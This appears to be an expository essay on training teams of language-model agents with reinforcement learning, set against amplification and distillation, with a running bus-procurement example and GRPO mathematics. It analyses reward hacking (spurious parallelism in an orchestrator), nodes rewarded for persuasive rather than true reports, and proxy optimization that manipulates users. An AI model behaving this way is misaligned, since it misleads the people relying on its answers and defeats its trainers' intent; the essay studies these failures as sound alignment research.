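# Training teams of language-model agents with reinforcement learning, compared with amplification and distillation

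## Amplification, distillation and reinforcement learning for agent teams

An agent team is a group of language-model instances that work on one task and exchange messages. Often one instance, the orchestrator, splits the task, assigns the parts to sub-agents and combines their reports into an answer. Developers can create a prompted team by only telling each instance its role, without changing the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). They can also train the team by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a high score. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) notes that most existing systems add a team structure to an already trained model, which has had no practice in deciding when to delegate, wording a sub-task or combining the results.

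*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed dividing a hard question among copies of a model. The scheme, developed at OpenAI and called amplification and distillation, was meant to train AI on work that no person could judge unaided. It predates trained agent teams but broadly resembles them. It drew the objection that hierarchies drift from their purpose, which applies to agent teams too. It is an open question whether training fixes a team's coordination failures. Training might instead reward new ones, especially work done to satisfy another level of the team rather than to complete the task.

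### One research task, from request to answer

Suppose a town council asks an agent team whether to replace its diesel buses with electric ones. The orchestrator decides to find out what the electric buses would cost over fifteen years, whether they can cover the town's routes, and how other towns have fared with them. It starts three sub-agents, each with written instructions for one question. The sub-agent working on routes splits its question between two new instances. One looks up the range of the bus on offer, and the other finds the longest distance that any bus in the town drives in a day. When they report back, the sub-agent compares the two numbers and sends a short report to the orchestrator, which weighs it against the reports on cost and on other towns and writes a recommendation.

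An execution tree shows agent instances as nodes and delegations as lines between them. In the definition that Gandhi and colleagues use, each node is one agent instance attempting one assigned task, the root is the original task, and a node's children are the sub-tasks that agent created. The bus question produces a tree of six nodes on three levels. The instance in charge of the routes is a sub-agent of the orchestrator and also acts as the orchestrator for its own two children.

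The shape of the tree doesn't have to be fixed beforehand. Gandhi and colleagues give the model a function that launches a new copy of the model on a stated goal and returns the copy's output to the caller. A parent can run its children all at once, or one after another when a later part depends on an earlier answer. Caps on the depth of the tree and on the number of steps per agent keep the run finite.

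Delegation lets a team work through more material than any single instance could hold. A model can take in only so much text at one time, its context window, and each new instance starts with an empty one. But this also means that the instance that looks up the range of the bus has only the information about the council that its instruction contains.

### The amplify-and-distill cycle

Christiano and colleagues started from the problem that training a system requires some way to judge how well it did, which is hard to get for some tasks. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph, but nobody can immediately score a transit plan whose effects take ten years to show. People usually train on a proxy instead, something measurable that tends to go with what they want, such as users' reported satisfaction. A system that optimizes this proxy hard enough may learn to manipulate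 the users.

Their alternative needs an overseer H, a human expert, and a model X that answers questions. One round goes like this:

1. H receives a question Q and writes a sub-question that would help to answer it.
2. A copy of X answers the sub-question. H reads the answer and asks another, for a fixed number of turns.
3. H combines what came back into an answer A. This is amplification, and Christiano and colleagues write $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$ for the composite of H and the copies of X.
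4. X trains on the pair (Q, A), so that it learns to give directly the answer that H and the copies reached together. This is distillation. The next round starts with the improved X.

At first X answers at random, so H works alone and can answer only some easy questions. X learns to copy those answers. H can then break slightly harder questions into easy ones for X to answer, X learns the answers to the harder questions, and the process repeats with still harder ones. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) describes the same process using a numbered series of models. The model $X_k$ answers the sub-questions, the combined answers train $X_{k+1}$, and $X_{k+1}$ then helps to train $X_{k+2}$. The paper adds that systems may also learn to find the sub-questions and combine the answers, which H does at first.

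The training cycle uses no outside score. The standard for a good answer is implicit in how H picks sub-questions and weighs the replies. In the bus question, for example, it is implicit in how much weight H gives to a cancelled service against a cheaper fleet. After training, X answers in one go, without the tree of sub-questions, and may use a method quite unlike the decomposition that produced its training answers.

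In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Christiano (posting as paulfchristiano, 2018) described an ideal limit of this process. A person, Hugh, has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on down an endless tree. This tree, called HCH for "Humans Consulting HCH", cannot be built. Christiano offered it as his best precise definition of a person's enlightened judgment, but he granted that it had plenty of problems and did not claim to know whether buildable versions would match that judgment. A commenter pointed out that a self-referential definition may have many solutions, some of them weird. A tree of fixed depth avoids this problem because the people on its bottom row answer without help.

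### The experiments of 2018

Christiano and colleagues tested the cycle on five small algorithmic problems. In one, X received a permutation, a rule that sends each of up to 64 items to some item in the same set, and had to work out where an item ends up after several applications of the rule. In the other four, X had to find the value of a variable defined through a chain of other variables, the sum of a function over all inputs that match a pattern, the distance between two points in a directed graph, or the tree in a forest that contains a given point.

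A hand-coded algorithm took the place of the human, H, and split each question into simpler ones. To find where twelve applications of the permutation send an item, for example, it asked X where six applications send it, then where six more send the result. For a single application, it read the true answer from the data. The researchers also trained a second model, H′, to imitate how the algorithm chose sub-questions and combined the answers, so that they could generate training data without calling the algorithm each time. X was trained by supervised learning to predict the answers that H′ and the copies of X had produced. The problems started at size 8 and grew whenever X predicted at least 85% of those answers correctly.

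X learned all five tasks. It needed modestly more training steps than a model that saw the true answers, and about twice the computation per question, since the team had to work out each training answer first. But amplification needed far less input from the expert, with between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the hand-coded H, depending on the task, compared with tens of millions of labelled examples for supervised learning. Splitting a question is easier to learn than answering it, and Christiano and colleagues expected this to hold for realistic tasks too, though with far larger numbers.

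Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that they had simplified the problem. A program could split every question cleanly, so the experiments did not test whether people can split messy real questions or whether a model could learn from people how to do so. Every task had known true answers, which made success easy to measure, but the method is meant for work where such answers are unavailable. The training questions already covered the sub-questions that would come up, which a designer would have to ensure in a realistic setting. X also learned by imitation, although they suspected that many important applications would instead derive a reward from the amplified system and train X to maximise it. The experiments gave evidence that the cycle can run stably without an outside objective, but only on problems that split cleanly.

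Later work addressed the messy questions but left out distillation. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023), from the research lab Ought, tested decomposition with language models on real scientific papers. A developer wrote a decomposition, ran it on papers with known answers, searched the trace of model calls for the step that had failed, rewrote that step and tried again. On held-out papers, accuracy rose from 25% to 65% for describing the placebo in a clinical trial, from 53% to 70% for judging whether participants had adhered to a treatment, and from 38% to 69% for questions about language-processing papers. These are large gains over simpler baselines, but a person with an answer key wrote the decompositions. Reppert and colleagues also cite Press and colleagues (2022), who found that a model got around 40% of composite questions wrong even when it had answered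 every sub-question correctly. That figure is dated because models have improved a great deal since, but the orchestrator in every agent team still has to combine correct parts, which is the step where the model failed.

### How a hierarchy loses the purpose of a question

Christiano and colleagues thought that managing many copies of X would be easier than managing a team of people. The collaboration need not be efficient, because even a 10% improvement over a single copy gives X something to learn from. The copies can work one after another. Each copy trains only to solve the problem it is given, so nobody has to manage incentives, politics or conflicting preferences.

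Critics of amplification doubt that this eliminates bureaucracy. In the bus example, the town is hilly and has hard winters, and the council fears that electric buses would stop halfway up a hill in January. The orchestrator asks a sub-agent whether electric buses can cover the town's routes. The sub-agent asks one child for the bus's rated range and another for the longest daily run. The first child finds 300 kilometres in the manufacturer's brochure, the second finds 240 in the timetable, and the sub-agent reports that the range exceeds the longest run by 60 kilometres. The orchestrator then tells the council that range is no obstacle, although the brochure's figure is for a flat road in mild weather. Every instance followed its instruction and every number was correct, but once the sub-agent asked for the "rated" range, neither it nor its children were working on the council's question.

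The name for this comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Lost Purposes*. Someone who drives to the supermarket for chocolate and finds none doesn't keep opening and closing the car door. But if an organisation pays people for each door they open, they will open doors even when doing so serves no purpose. Yudkowsky gives the example of a Soviet shoe factory that beat its quota by making many tiny shoes, and argues that some information and some incentive are lost at each link between an action and its consequence.

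The two losses do not apply equally to copies of a model. The shoe factory was rewarded for meeting its quota. In the bus team, no instance stood to gain from the brochure's figure, but the council's worry about January was never passed on to the level where it mattered. So if copies of X really have no politics, they would avoid the factory's problem but could still have the bus team's.

Critics add that even small organisations whose members share a goal have trouble coordinating, since it takes work to find out what matters to somebody else. They also argue that in a very large tree, some nodes will return answers that are more persuasive than true. If the nodes above are more likely to pass on persuasive answers, the answer that reaches the top will have been selected for persuasiveness, even if every node is well-intentioned. Defenders reply that identical copies have less to quarrel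 about than employees, that no outside authority forces clumsy rules on them, and that small teams of people often beat individuals. Both sides argued mostly from human organisations. Teams of language models now exist, so researchers can measure how often they fail in these ways.

### Reinforcement learning and the group-relative advantage

Reinforcement learning gives the team a score to raise, somewhat like a factory's quota. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each at random according to probabilities set by its weights. To train it by reinforcement learning, developers have it write complete outputs for a question, score them, and adjust the weights so that the tokens of high-scoring outputs become more probable and those of low-scoring outputs less probable. The score, or reward, can come from a program that checks the answer or from another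 model that judges it. An outcome reward scores only the final answer.

A raw reward is a poor guide to the size of the adjustment. A score of 0.6 may be excellent on a hard question and feeble on an easy one. Training therefore works with the advantage, which is how much better an output scored than some baseline. An established method, proximal policy optimization or PPO, trains a second model to predict the baseline, and this second model is typically about as large as the first. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, group relative policy optimization (GRPO): let the model answer the same question several times and take the average score of the group as the baseline. The advantage of output $i$ is then

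$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G) + \delta}$$

Here $G$ is the number of outputs the model writes for the question, and $r_i$ is the reward of output $i$. The mean is the average of all $G$ rewards, and std is their standard deviation, which measures their spread. *OR Else* (2026) adds the small positive constant $\delta$ to the original formula to prevent division by zero when all rewards are equal. $A_i$ is positive when the reward of output $i$ is above the group's mean. With an outcome reward, every token of output $i$ gets the same $A_i$.

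Suppose a model attempts a question four times and the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the successful attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. (Some implementations compute the standard deviation with $G-1$ in place of $G$, which gives +1.5 and −0.5.) If all four attempts had failed, every advantage would be zero, and the model would learn nothing from the scores. To keep updates small, the method stops rewarding a change in a token's probability once the ratio of the new probability to the old passes a set limit, and it penalizes the model for drifting far from a reference copy.

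*DeepSeekMath* tested group-relative training on a model with 7 billion weights, using about 144,000 mathematics questions and 64 outputs per question. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. DeepSeek later used the same method at larger scale to train its reasoning model R1.

Researchers have since criticized details of GRPO. Dividing by the standard deviation inflates the advantage on questions where nearly all outputs got the same score. If one output in 64 is right, its advantage is about 7.9; if half are right, each correct one gets 1. Without the division, these values would be 0.98 and 0.5. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports a proposal to drop the divisor for this reason, but notes that questions on which only a few outputs succeed would then count for less,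 though a model may have the most to learn from them. *OR Else* mentions another bias, towards longer responses. GRPO averages over the tokens of each output, so a long failure is penalized less per token than a short one.

Gandhi and colleagues omit the divisor when training teams. They run several complete execution trees on the same task and compare each tree with the average root reward of the others, a leave-one-out baseline. With root rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the orchestrator of the successful tree gets an advantage of 1 and the other three orchestrators get −0.33 each. For the orchestrators, this advantage is the numerator of the group-relative formula multiplied by $G/(G-1)$, so only the scale differs.

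Training on the outcome reward alone causes problems further down the tree. Suppose the council's advisers score the recommendation on the buses at zero and some of the other runs do better. All six instances then get the same negative advantage. The instance that found the longest run in the timetable made no mistake, but the update makes each of its tokens less likely, just as it does for the instance that wrote "rated". Some of this unfairness slowly averages out over many runs. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) also takes its baseline from the root outcomes of the other trees, but it gives each node its own score, so an intermediate node can earn positive credit in a tree that failed. The score comes from a rubric, a list of criteria for the node's task, and training also rewards writing good rubrics.

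## How far training a team resembles amplification and distillation

Amplification and distillation, like reinforcement learning on a team, relies on several copies of a model doing better together than one copy does alone. Both methods then use the group's work to train the model. But Christiano and colleagues wanted the model to learn the group's answers so that it could answer without the group, whereas most developers who train teams keep the group and teach it to work better.

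### The elements compared

The table sets the 2018 scheme beside a team in which reinforcement learning updates both the orchestrator and the sub-agents.

| Element | Amplification and distillation | Jointly trained team |
|---|---|---|
| Who oversees | A person H, or a model H′ that imitates H's decisions | An orchestrator, which is itself a model |
| Who answers sub-questions | Copies of the current X | Sub-agents, which may or may not share the orchestrator's weights |
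| Where sub-questions come from | H writes them | The orchestrator writes them, and training changes how it does so |
| What the model trains on | The answers that H and the copies reached together | Its own outputs, weighted by their advantage |
| What sets the standard | H's choices in splitting and combining | An answer key, a test program or a judge model |
| What becomes of the tree | X learns to answer without it | The team still needs it after training |
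| Whether the cycle repeats | Yes, with the improved X in the next round | Partly: the new weights fill the next batch of trees, but no step removes the tree |

The orchestrator has the same role as H but lacks H's authority. OpenAI's summary of the proposal, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), describes the technique as a way to demonstrate how to split a task instead of supplying labelled data or a reward function. H's decisions therefore set the standard, whereas an orchestrator makes the same decisions and then receives a score from outside the tree, which may conflict with them.

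Christiano and colleagues considered their method close to expert iteration, the approach behind the game-playing program AlphaZero. In expert iteration, a search finds better moves than the network would choose alone, and the network learns to predict those moves, which makes the next search stronger. The main difference they saw was that expert iteration has an external objective, such as winning at Go, and amplification does not. In that respect, a team trained with an answer key is closer to AlphaZero than to amplification, though AlphaZero, unlike the team, trains its network to predict what the search found.

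The 2018 scheme splits a question only once per round and builds depth over successive rounds, whereas a trained team delegates through several levels in a single run. An investigator who wants to know why the bus team went wrong can therefore read the delegation in which the word "rated" appeared. If X had learned that habit in an earlier round of the 2018 scheme, its answer would not show the step.

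In the form Christiano and colleagues tested, amplification also involves only asking and answering questions. Everitt and colleagues consider it a safety advantage that question-answering systems do not act on the world directly or plan far ahead. Agent teams browse the web and run code, often for many steps before they report, so training can reinforce how they act as well as how they answer.

### Four kinds of trained team

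Trained systems fall into four kinds, depending on which agents' weights change. Developers can train the orchestrator and leave the sub-agents unchanged, as Moonshot AI did for its Kimi model. The orchestrator then learns to do H's job. It most closely resembles H′ in the 2018 experiments, although H′ learned from demonstrations and the orchestrator learns from a score. This reproduces the amplification half of the cycle with a trained overseer. The sub-agents don't improve, so all the improvement has to come from the orchestrator managing them better.

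A team can also consist of separate models that train together, each with its own weights and role. The helpers then improve too, as they do in amplification, but the gains don't collect in a single X, because what the searcher learns, for example, stays in the searcher's weights. *ProST* (2025) describes a related supervised method, in which each agent learns from examples of its own role. Good transcripts of teams at work were hard to get, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrote 2,844 successful single-agent transcripts as if a team had done the work, which gave 2,708 valid ones. The agents therefore learned a division of labour that Claude had added afterwards to work done by a single agent.

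Putting one model at every node, as Gandhi and colleagues do, comes closest to the repeating cycle of amplification and distillation. A single update improves the orchestrator and all the sub-agents in the next run, much as a better X improves the whole of $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$. The distillation half is still missing, since the model isn't trained to reproduce the tree's answer without a tree. Some distillation may happen anyway, because a model that becomes good at a sub-task in the lower nodes may stop delegating it at higher nodes.

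In the remaining kind, developers record a team's runs, fine-tune one model on the transcripts and then use that model alone. The survey *Beyond Pipelines* (2025) presents this as an alternative to reinforcement learning on the team, since either can put collaborative behaviour into a model's weights. Fine-tuning on the transcripts is the most literal version of distillation in use, but developers generally do it only once. They do not put the student back into a team to produce harder training data, so they skip the amplification step that is supposed to take X beyond its teacher's level.

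### Distilling a team into one model

The survey *Deep Research* (2025) defines multi-agent distillation as training a single student on data written by a team of specialised agents, such as a planner, a tool caller and a verifier. It classes this as strong-to-weak distillation, in which a powerful system teaches a smaller model. Christiano and colleagues intended the opposite, that X would learn from a team of its own copies. One of the survey's examples, MaskSearch, used a planner, a query rewriter and an observer to produce 58,000 verified transcripts. In medicine, *Meissa* (2026) trains one model to imitate a frontier model's transcripts, which range from direct answers to multi-agent collaborations of up to twelve steps.

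Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Agents*, give one of the fullest accounts. They ran OAgents, an open-source team of agents, on a large set of tasks and recorded which agent acted at each point, the state of the reasoning before it acted, and what it produced. They then rewrote each run as one continuous text in which tags mark the former roles: a plan, a search, a reflection, a double-check, an answer. The student learned to write such texts token by token, apart from the passages returned by tools. It still plans and checks its work as the team did, but in a single text that it can see in full. In the bus example, the student could refer back to the council's worry about January while looking up the range.

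Before training, they removed transcripts of runs with fewer than five interactions, which they considered too easy, and runs with a wrong answer, redundant tool calls or a failure to follow instructions. They gave less weight to runs without any self-criticism. For search questions, they gave extra weight to runs in which the double-checking agent first rated an answer as unreliable and the team then found the right one. The filtering left 16,433 transcripts for web tasks, plus a larger set for programming and mathematics. They then trained the single model with reinforcement learning, using a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

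On 103 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches and several steps of reasoning, a student with 32 billion weights scored 50.5% after imitation and 55.3% after reinforcement learning. OAgents itself, running on the much stronger model GPT-4.1, scored 58.3%, or three more correct answers than the student after reinforcement learning. On ten sampled questions, the student used about 24,000 tokens on average, 84.6% fewer than the roughly 156,000 OAgents used.

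These results show that one model can come close to a team at a fraction of the cost, but they show less clearly how much of the gain came from the team. On five sets of competition mathematics, the 32-billion student averaged 36.6% before training, 60.0% after imitation and 78.0% after reinforcement learning, so nearly half of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, which didn't involve a team. The untrained model also had no tools in that comparison, so some of the gain may have come from tools. Before reinforcement learning, other models of the same size, fine-tuned on other transcripts, scored between 35.0% and 46.6% on GAIA. These scores are below the 50.5% of *Chain-of-Agents*, but the sets of transcripts differ in more than whether a team wrote them.

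Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AgentArk*, distilled debates, which are closer to amplification because all the debaters are copies of one model. Five copies answer the same question, read one another's reasoning and revise, until they agree or run out of rounds. The researchers kept reasoning that led to the right answer, and preferred cases in which an agent started wrong and corrected itself after criticism. They passed it on in three ways:

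- The student imitates the reasoning and the answer.
- A strong model picks out up to three correct but different lines of reasoning per question, and the student imitates all of them.
- A separate model learns to score single steps of reasoning, with higher scores for steps that fit the debaters' consensus, and the student trains by GRPO to raise that score.

Across 120 experiments, the students improved on the untrained single agent by 4.8% on average and stayed slightly below the debating team. Scoring the steps gave the most consistent gains. On kinds of questions the students had not trained on, the average gain was only 1% to 3%. Increasing the number of debaters to ten or twenty helped a student with 8 billion weights a little and sometimes made one with 0.6 billion worse.

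The benefit nearly vanished when the team did not debate. With transcripts from AgentVerse, another framework for organising agents, the best result on GSM8K rose from 88.17% to 88.53%, and the best on a set of medical questions from 59.65% to 59.85%. These changes are tiny, and plain imitation lowered the GSM8K score by 0.05 points, though Luo and colleagues call the improvement consistent across types of team. Since the debaters were mostly much larger than the students, it is also hard to tell how much the students learned from debate and how much from a bigger model.

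A transcript may leave out part of what made a team succeed. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) notes that this knowledge can be spread across the model's behaviour, the files and other artifacts the agents accumulate, and decisions made during the run. This mattered less for X, because the 2018 tree had no files or tools.

### Whether the student inherits the team's mistakes

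Both groups used known answers to discard runs that ended badly, so the students never trained on those runs. This filter still keeps transcripts that reach the right answer through a bad step. Both groups also deliberately kept early mistakes in the training data if a correction followed. Their main results do not measure how often a student repeats its team's errors. To measure this, researchers could take the questions the team got wrong and check whether the student gives the team's wrong answer more often after training than before.

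Luo and colleagues did test the student on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The overlap in wording between the student's answers and the reference answers rose from 0.60 to 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is weak evidence, because two answers can share most of their words and still disagree, and the misconceptions in TruthfulQA may not be the ones the debaters shared. A language model also graded the students' reasoning and found more checking of intermediate steps. According to the paper's text, the step-scoring method got the best grade on every criterion, but in the paper's table the method with several lines of reasoning scored higher on two of the four.

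The data that the filters removed is probably the most important part for amplification. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) sorted 100 failed debates by hand. In 65% of them the agents had reinforced one another's wrong assumptions, and in 17% an agent had found the right answer but the final step of combining the answers missed it. An answer key would have kept all 100 debates out of a training set, but amplification has no answer key. The wrong answers would have gone into training, and the next round would have used an X that had learned them.

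Even from correct runs, an agent can learn to work as a team did without learning to produce accurate answers. Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *From Multi-Agent to Single-Agent*, copied a team's workflow into a "skill", a package of instructions and tools for one agent, without changing any weights. The task was to estimate causal effects from data. On the same problems, adding guidance from the team's workflow raised the agent's score for picking the right statistical method by 19.6 points, but lowered its score for how close its estimate came to the true value by 10.3 points. An evaluator who checked only whether the agent worked as the team did would have missed this drop in accuracy.

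### The argument from trained teams to amplification

Researchers have built many agent teams but hardly any full amplification systems, so it would be useful to learn about amplification from the teams' failures. We can do this only if a trained team has the same structure as an amplified system, training puts the same pressure on the nodes in both, and the failures come from this structure and would persist with better models.

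Training a team is fairly similar in structure to amplification. In both, a parent sees a child's report but little of the work behind it, and a child sees only what its parent wrote down. John Wentworth's criticism of problem factorization, which means splitting a problem into parts for separate workers to solve, applies equally to both. He doubts that hard problems split well and points to how badly groups of people do at it. Training an orchestrator is a new test of this, because the orchestrator gets thousands of attempts and a score for each. If it still can't find a workable split for some class of problem, there is less reason to expect H would.

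One objection to the comparison is that an agent team's tree includes no human. In amplification, a person supplies the standard and might also catch errors that a model lets pass. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports this contrast in its title, which suggests that replacing the person with a model could cause failures that amplification would avoid.

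But the human in amplification does less than the objection implies, since H′ can take over most of H's work. Proponents have also considered starting without a person, from a model with a simple core of trustworthy reasoning. So a failure between a sub-agent and its children carries over to amplification better than one at the top of the tree, where a person who knows what the council wants could still object.

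Another objection is that a trained team's final answer can usually be checked against an answer key, which amplification would have to do without. This makes a team's failures better evidence about amplification than its successes. A success may be due to the answer key. But if a team keeps losing track of its task even when the answer key penalises the result, that is stronger evidence against amplification, which lacks this correction. The exception is a failure caused by the score itself, such as work that games a test, because a system without the test would have no incentive to produce it.

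### Imitation, approval and the pressure on each node

Whether the nodes are under the same pressure depends on which version of amplification one has in mind. In the version of 2018, which alignment researchers call imitative, X trains to make the amplified system's answer as probable as possible. For a question $Q$ and the amplified answer $A$, training maximises

$$\log p_\theta(A \mid Q)$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that X, with weights $\theta$, gives to an answer. A node that trains by reinforcement learning instead maximises its expected score:

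$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid Q)}\,[\,V(Q, a)\,]$$

Here $a$ is an answer that the model itself produces, and $V$ is the score that a judge or a program gives it.

With imitation, the target is fixed before X writes anything. Everitt and colleagues note that in supervised learning generally, the system's output has no influence on the label it is trained towards. A score, however, depends on the output. Suppose a sub-agent could tell the orchestrator either that the range is probably sufficient but it found no winter figures, or that the range is sufficient with 60 kilometres to spare. If the judge gives the cautious report 0.6 and the confident one 0.8, training makes confident reports more likely, whether or not the buses can get up the hill. If X were trained by imitation, it would write the confident report only if the amplified system had written one.

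The best objection to treating proxy-pleasing in trained teams as evidence about amplification is that a node trained by pure imitation has no score to raise. It can still learn a bad habit from the answers it copies, but its training does not search for new ways to impress a judge.

But amplification has an approval-based version too. The developer asks the amplified system to rate X's answer to $Q$ instead of giving its own, and X trains to raise that rating. $V$ is then the opinion of H and the copies. Christiano and colleagues had this kind of reward in mind for later applications. The step-scoring method in *AgentArk* already comes close to it. A scorer learns what the debaters' consensus favours, and the student trains to raise its score, though the scorer was also trained with labels of right and wrong steps. The second premise holds for a system like this, and evidence that sub-agents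 learn to do what their judges rate highly is directly relevant.

A defender of approval-based amplification can still argue that its judge should be stronger than the agent being judged, because a whole team rates the answer of a single copy. In a trained team, the judge may be one model that is no better than the agent it scores. Luo and colleagues found that the strength of the scorer mattered more than the size of the student, and that weak scorers limited the gains. A study that finds proxy-pleasing under a weak judge therefore doesn't show how much of it a strong judge would prevent. The defender can add that X would train on the rating of one answer at a time, without planning for later ratings, while an agent's reward often depends on a long series of actions.

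Nor does imitation exclude pressure from a reward as cleanly as the formulas suggest. A person in an imitative tree could try out many candidate answers and pass on whichever one the copies of X rate highest, and X would then be imitating a search for approval. Filtering has a similar effect. Let $r(\tau)$ be 1 if a transcript $\tau$ ends in the right answer and 0 if it does not. When a model trains on its own transcripts, the gradient of its expected reward is

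$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r(\tau)] = \mathbb{E}[\,r(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)\,]$$

The right-hand side is imitation of only the correct transcripts. In *Chain-of-Agents* and *AgentArk*, the transcripts came from another system, so the equality does not hold exactly, but the student still learned from runs that had passed a test of success. If the filter were a judge's opinion instead of an answer key, it would select for whatever persuades the judge.

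The idea of approval can also be separated from the cycle of amplification and distillation that was supposed to produce it. *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* predicts that the amplification algorithms will work badly but argues for keeping the aim of an AI that does only what its supervisors would want. Evidence that trees of agents coordinate badly would count against those algorithms but not against that aim.

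### Bad structure or weak models

The third premise has the least support, because much of the evidence of failure comes from models that are weak by the standards of late 2026. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) had models discuss logic puzzles and found that the weaker ones could not tell good reasoning from bad. In groups of one size, agents corrected themselves in 93% of cases when the teammate supplying arguments was the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, but in only 80% when it was the stronger GPT-5 mini. This inability to judge good arguments looks like a limit of the models, and it should shrink as they improve.

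Other failures come from using copies of the same model, which amplification also does. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had teams of identical small models estimate unknown quantities. The average error was 2.281 orders of magnitude for a single agent, 2.251 for five agents combined, and 2.233 for the same five after debate. Five agents with debate therefore reduced the error of a single agent by 2.1%, using fifteen times the computation. Debate brought the agents' answers closer together but did not remove their shared error, so their agreement did not show that they were right. In a separate comparison, agents that reread only their own previous answer improved about as much as agents that saw their teammates' answers.

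The models were small and the estimates rough, and debate cut the error by 5.5% and 8.0% on two easier sets. A stronger model will make fewer mistakes, but its copies will still tend to make the same ones. The paper draws no conclusion about teams of different models, which might not share as many errors. Amplification can't use such a team without giving up the single model X that learns from its own copies.

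A cleaner test would keep the team's structure and instructions fixed, replace the models with stronger ones and see which failures remain. The bus team would probably make its mistake less often. A stronger sub-agent might ask for the range in winter even though its instruction didn't mention winter, but only if its parent had told it the town was cold.

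## Training only the orchestrator while the sub-agents stay fixed

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained only the orchestrator of its Agent Swarm and kept the sub-agents' weights fixed, or "frozen". Agent Swarm is a mode of Kimi K2.5, a model with about a trillion weights that the company released in January 2026. The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) calls the method parallel-agent reinforcement learning.

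In Agent Swarm, the orchestrator has ordinary tools, such as web search, and tools for creating sub-agents and giving them tasks. It decides how many sub-agents to create, what each should specialise in and when to start them. The sub-agents in a group work at the same time, each with its own context window, and return only the relevant results. During training, they run on copies of the model saved at an intermediate stage, and these copies stay fixed.

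### Why developers freeze the sub-agents

*Kimi K2.5* freezes the sub-agents because credit assignment is unclear and training is unstable. Whether the final answer is right or wrong doesn't show which sub-agents worked well, and freezing them avoids having to decide which to reward.

The mathematics is short. Let $a_t$ be what the orchestrator writes at turn $t$, including any instructions to sub-agents, and let $o_t$ be what comes back. Let $h_t$ be the text the orchestrator has in front of it before that turn. A whole run $\tau$ then has the probability

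$$p_\theta(\tau) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\, P(o_t \mid a_t)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the orchestrator with weights $\theta$, and $P$ describes how the sub-agents respond to instructions. Training needs the gradient of the logarithm of this probability. Since $\theta$ doesn't appear in $P$, the sub-agents' part drops out:

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau) = \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

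A sub-agent's report is therefore an observation, like a page of search results. It affects what the orchestrator does next and whether the run succeeds, but training doesn't make the report itself more or less likely.

In the bus example, the instance that read the timetable correctly would no longer receive a negative update for another instance's reliance on the brochure. The instance that relied on the brochure would not be corrected either. Only the orchestrator would receive a negative update, and it may not have caused the error, since a sub-agent can make a mistake even when its instructions are well worded.

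This unfairness averages out better than it would if the sub-agents were also learning. Suppose that an instruction to check whether the buses can run the routes in January leads to a correct recommendation in 80% of runs, and the same instruction without the month does so in 50%. The better instruction will sometimes fail when the worse one succeeds, but over many runs it has the higher average advantage. The two success rates stay the same because the sub-agents' responses to each wording don't change with training. If the sub-agents were also learning, both rates would shift, and the orchestrator might adapt to sub-agent behavior that was about to change.

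Like Gandhi and colleagues, Moonshot leaves the standard deviation out of the advantage. It also ignores any token whose probability has moved too far since the model produced the run, whether the advantage is positive or negative. Moonshot found that ignoring these tokens was essential for stable training on long tasks with many tool calls, so freezing the sub-agents does not guarantee stability on its own.

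Freezing the sub-agents also lets developers save computation by using smaller models. Moonshot first trained the orchestrator with small sub-agents, then switched to larger ones. The switch changes the orchestrator's environment partway through training, so an orchestrator that has learned to split a task very finely for a weak sub-agent may have to learn to delegate larger pieces to a strong one.

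### The reward, serial collapse and spurious parallelism

For a task $x$ and a solution $y$, the orchestrator's reward is

$$r(x,y) = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}(x,y)$$

The first term, $r_{\text{parallel}}$, rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents, and $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards it when they complete their assigned tasks. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much these two auxiliary rewards count relative to the last term, $r_{\text{perf}}$, which scores the success and quality of the final solution. Moonshot gradually lowers both weights to zero during training, until only $r_{\text{perf}}$ remains.

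The reward for creating sub-agents is a remedy for serial collapse, in which the orchestrator settles into doing everything itself although it could delegate. *Kimi K2.5* describes this as a local optimum, a strategy that small changes only make worse although a very different one would be better. An untrained orchestrator might succeed on 50% of tasks alone and on only 30% when it delegates clumsily, even if skilled delegation would succeed on 70%. Training on the outcome would then make delegation rarer, and the orchestrator would get less and less practice at it. A bonus for creating sub-agents keeps it trying. (A later help page, Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm*, uses "serial collapse" for handing everything to one sub-agent, which is a different mistake with the same loss of parallel work.)

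But a bonus for creating sub-agents also rewards creating useless ones. In spurious parallelism, the orchestrator launches many sub-agents without meaningfully dividing the task. *Kimi K2.5* classes this as reward hacking, which means raising a score in a way the designers did not intend. Moonshot added $r_{\text{finish}}$ to prevent it.

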